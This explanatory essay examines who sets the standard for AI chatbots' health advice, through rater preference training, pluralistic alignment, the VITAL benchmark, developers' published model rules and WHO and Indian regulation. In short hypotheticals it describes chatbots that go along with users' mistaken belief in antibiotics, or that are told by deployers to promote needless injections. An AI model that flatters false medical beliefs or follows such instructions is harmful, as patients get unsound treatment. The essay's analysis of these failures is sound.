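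Steingrüber and Baum also ask who decides the rules of the vote, since people may reasonably reject those too. They worry that everyone affected might agree only on principles too weak to guide a system, and they lean towards combining expert judgement with public participation. For a sore throat, a guideline panel could estimate how many people antibiotics help, a citizens' assembly could decide how much weight to give antibiotic resistance, and the singer could say how much Thursday's concert matters to her. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also favours principles that emerge from fair public deliberation, and allows them to vary somewhat with local customs. An Indian assembly and a Danish one could differ on involving the family in a diagnosis while agreeing about antibiotics.

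*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that the popular rule that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless gives too little guidance when several parties have claims. For example, when a parent asks for loperamide for a toddler, the answer that seems most helpful to the parent may harm the child.

### How raters choose without knowing it

In practice, developers may settle the standard without such a procedure when they train a model on raters' choices between pairs of its answers. Ziems and colleagues point out that the raters' judgements become the "human preferences" in the model, although managers and clients often decide which values the raters should apply.

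Raters still have influence when they work from written principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines their freedom to decide which answer is better when principles conflict or are unclear. A rater who must reward answers that are both "caring" and "accurate" may think that offering the man an antibiotic is caring and refusing it is accurate. Whichever answer she picks, she ranks one principle above the other, and others may never learn why.

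The standard way to learn from such comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a score called a reward. The gap between two rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

lead of customary advice = ln(share who prefer customary advice ÷ share who prefer guideline advice)

In the Bangalore study, Raghunath and colleagues found that 72% of less educated participants and 36% of graduates preferred the customary chatbot when the guideline chatbot gave no explanation. If both groups had been rating answers for a developer, customary advice would lead by ln(0.72 ÷ 0.28), or about 0.94, among the less educated participants and trail by about 0.58 among the graduates.

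Training can turn a modest lead into near-unanimity. In the usual method, the developer rewards the model for high-scoring answers but penalises it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. A number called β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, and in the ideal case:

odds of customary advice after training = odds before training × e^(lead ÷ β)

The table assumes that the model started out equally likely to give either answer, and that β is 0.1, a common setting.

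| Raters | Prefer customary advice | Lead of customary advice | Customary answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 72% | +0.94 | over 99.9% |
| All participants | 54% | +0.16 | about 83% |
| Graduates | 36% | −0.58 | about 0.3% |

This calculation is only an illustration. The percentages are of people who chose a chatbot for at least two of three illnesses, whereas the formula uses single comparisons of two answers. Real developers also use many kinds of raters and questions, and often add checks by doctors. But the result can depend heavily on who is recruited. At these rates, customary advice would be preferred whenever less educated people made up more than about 39% of the raters. A manager who set the raters' pay and language requirements to fit a budget could therefore determine what the chatbot says about colds without intending to.

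Raters' preferences also depend on which answers they are shown. When the guideline answer included a contextual explanation, only 15% of participants preferred the chatbot that gave customary advice, which would put customary advice about 1.73 behind in log-odds. A developer who never shows raters a guideline answer with an explanation can't learn that they would prefer it.

In MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that neither human ratings nor a written constitution gives an AI's morally controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum object that ratings and constitutions are ways of putting a standard into a model, and that experts or the public could choose the standard beforehand. That is true, but if nobody does, the ratings determine the standard. A developer can limit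 the ratings' influence by first checking treatments against clinical guidelines, then asking raters which of the medically sound answers is clearer or kinder.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Some researchers want models to represent people's differences instead of averaging them away. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. A model could present all the reasonable answers to a question, which the paper calls Overton pluralism after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. It could be steerable, answering faithfully from whichever perspective someone selects. Or it could be distributional, giving each answer as often as a particular population would.

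A distributional model would treat the man with the cold worst. If it matched the participants in the first Bangalore experiment, it would recommend antibiotics in roughly half of its conversations and rest in the others, so each patient's advice would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model repeats harmful opinions when they are common. It is useful for predicting survey results, but even a singer with a sore throat, who faces a real choice, needs advice based on her own priorities rather than those of a randomly chosen neighbour.

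A steerable model could answer as someone in Bangalore who trusts antibiotics. This might help a developer anticipate the man's objections and write an explanation that suits his context. That answer would fail as medical advice, because steering changes the model's perspective, not what the drug does. Steering works better for values. For example, the singer could tell the model to prioritize a quick recovery, as long as it still described the side effects accurately.

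Presenting all reasonable answers suits her well because she could compare treating, testing and waiting. Whether it suits the man depends on what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Antibiotics for a cold would qualify in Bangalore by the second test. They allow developers to add restrictions such as safety, and suggest stating how strong the support for each answer is, to avoid false balance. For a question about what a drug does, that support should be evidence, not popularity. The list for the man's cold would then leave out antibiotics, although the chatbot could still mention them to explain why.

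*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested all three kinds of pluralism on health questions. Its benchmark contains about 13,000 short situations, such as "Abstain from vaccination", and about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from surveys and collections of moral dilemmas. The eight models tested, all now old, included ChatGPT and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

To measure the first kind, they used software to estimate what share of the values relevant to a situation each answer covered. For vaccination, these values were health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. Gemma-7B scored highest, at 40.6%, when instructed to be pluralistic. The same instruction raised ChatGPT's coverage from 26.7% to 32.2%. A more elaborate method, in which the main model drew on the output of several smaller models trained on different communities' perspectives, reduced ChatGPT's coverage to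 18.1%. This method also did worse than the simple instruction in the versions of the other seven models that had been trained on human preferences.

The elaborate method matched how populations answer surveys better, but models without preference training generally matched those answers best. Sorensen and colleagues also found early signs that preference training narrows the range of a model's answers. The Bradley-Terry example suggests one reason, since a 54% majority among raters became 83% of the model's answers.

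VITAL is little help in judging whether advice is sound. An answer on vaccination can cover all three values without mentioning that vaccines work. Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues discuss an example in which a person with only one kidney considers donating it. The researchers favour the answer that covers more perspectives, including cultural and religious beliefs. The most important fact is that the person would need dialysis or a transplant to survive after donating. Human checkers also judged about a fifth of the items in a sample to be unrelated to health.

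### What developers' rules say

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, as a "formal framework for model behavior" with a chain of command. The model gives priority to OpenAI's instructions, then to those of the deployer (OpenAI's term is "developer"), then to the user's, although deployers and users can override many of the guidelines. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Thezvi's commentary on the early 2025 version, points out that whoever occupies the top level can change all the other rules. OpenAI therefore keeps the final say, even though it gives much of the daily control to others.

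OpenAI (2025) told its models to try to avoid factual errors, express uncertainty and give users "the information they need to make their own informed decisions". In versions of these instructions from that year, it also asked for culturally relevant answers but warned against false balance where the evidence strongly favours one side. It restricted definitive medical advice by default but let deployers lift the restriction. A clinic chain could therefore have its chatbot recommend a treatment directly, so the quality of the chain's own standard matters more.

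OpenAI has revised the document twice since the summer. The August update clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). "Which antibiotic should I take for my cold?" contains such a premise, and a model that simply named a drug would be accepting it. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that the latest version, from 29 October, has clearer guidance on memory, personalisation and human intent. Personalisation makes it more important to distinguish a user's values from their factual beliefs, because a model that remembers a user's belief in antibiotics has more opportunities to go along with it.

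Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explanation than on fixed rules. Under it, Claude should hold back its opinions where informed people disagree because of their values, but where the evidence is clear, it should "say so plainly", even if some people won't like it. Claude should also give people from many traditions and worldviews reason to welcome it, and avoid flattening their differences. Deployers may restrict and adjust what Claude does but may not turn it against its users' basic interests. For the three Bangalore patients, this guidance favours the guideline treatment with a considerate explanation, and would give Claude grounds to refuse if a clinic chain told it to promote needless injections.

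Both companies' documents address whose instructions take priority more directly than whose medical evidence is best. The companies wrote these rules and can change them. OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", but people who comment on a draft have no power to reject it.

### What the WHO and India ask for

The WHO published guidance in 2024 on large multimodal models, which can handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. It recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve these models for use in health care. It also recommends that independent auditors examine the models after release and publish separate results for user groups defined by, for example, age, race or disability. If auditors also compared users by education, they could detect a chatbot that gave customary advice more often to people with less schooling.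 The WHO also wants developers to involve patients and health workers from the early stages of design, and to build models for well-defined tasks that the models can perform accurately. These recommendations bind companies only where governments make them law.

India has a much stricter rule on paper. Its 2020 Telemedicine Practice Guidelines, issued by the health ministry and the medical regulator at the time, state that AI platforms are "not allowed to counsel the patients or prescribe any medicines". AI may assist a registered doctor, but the doctor has to deliver the advice. Read literally, the rule would stop a telemedicine chatbot from recommending azithromycin or even telling the man to rest.

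The guidelines' main sanction is to blacklist a platform, which bars doctors from using it to see patients. This seriously threatens a telemedicine company but hardly affects a general chatbot with no doctors. India's medical device rules are also limited. Since 2020 the national drug regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, has applied them to software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease. A developer can describe its chatbot as a source of general information and argue that it isn't a medical device, even though the man with the cold uses it as he would use a doctor.

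Indian regulators could close part of this gap without choosing every answer. They could require any company whose chatbot gives health advice in India to name the guidelines it follows and disclose any instruction from a deployer to depart from them. They could also test the chatbot by changing only the language a test user writes in or the trust in antibiotics they express, and publish any difference in the treatment it recommends.
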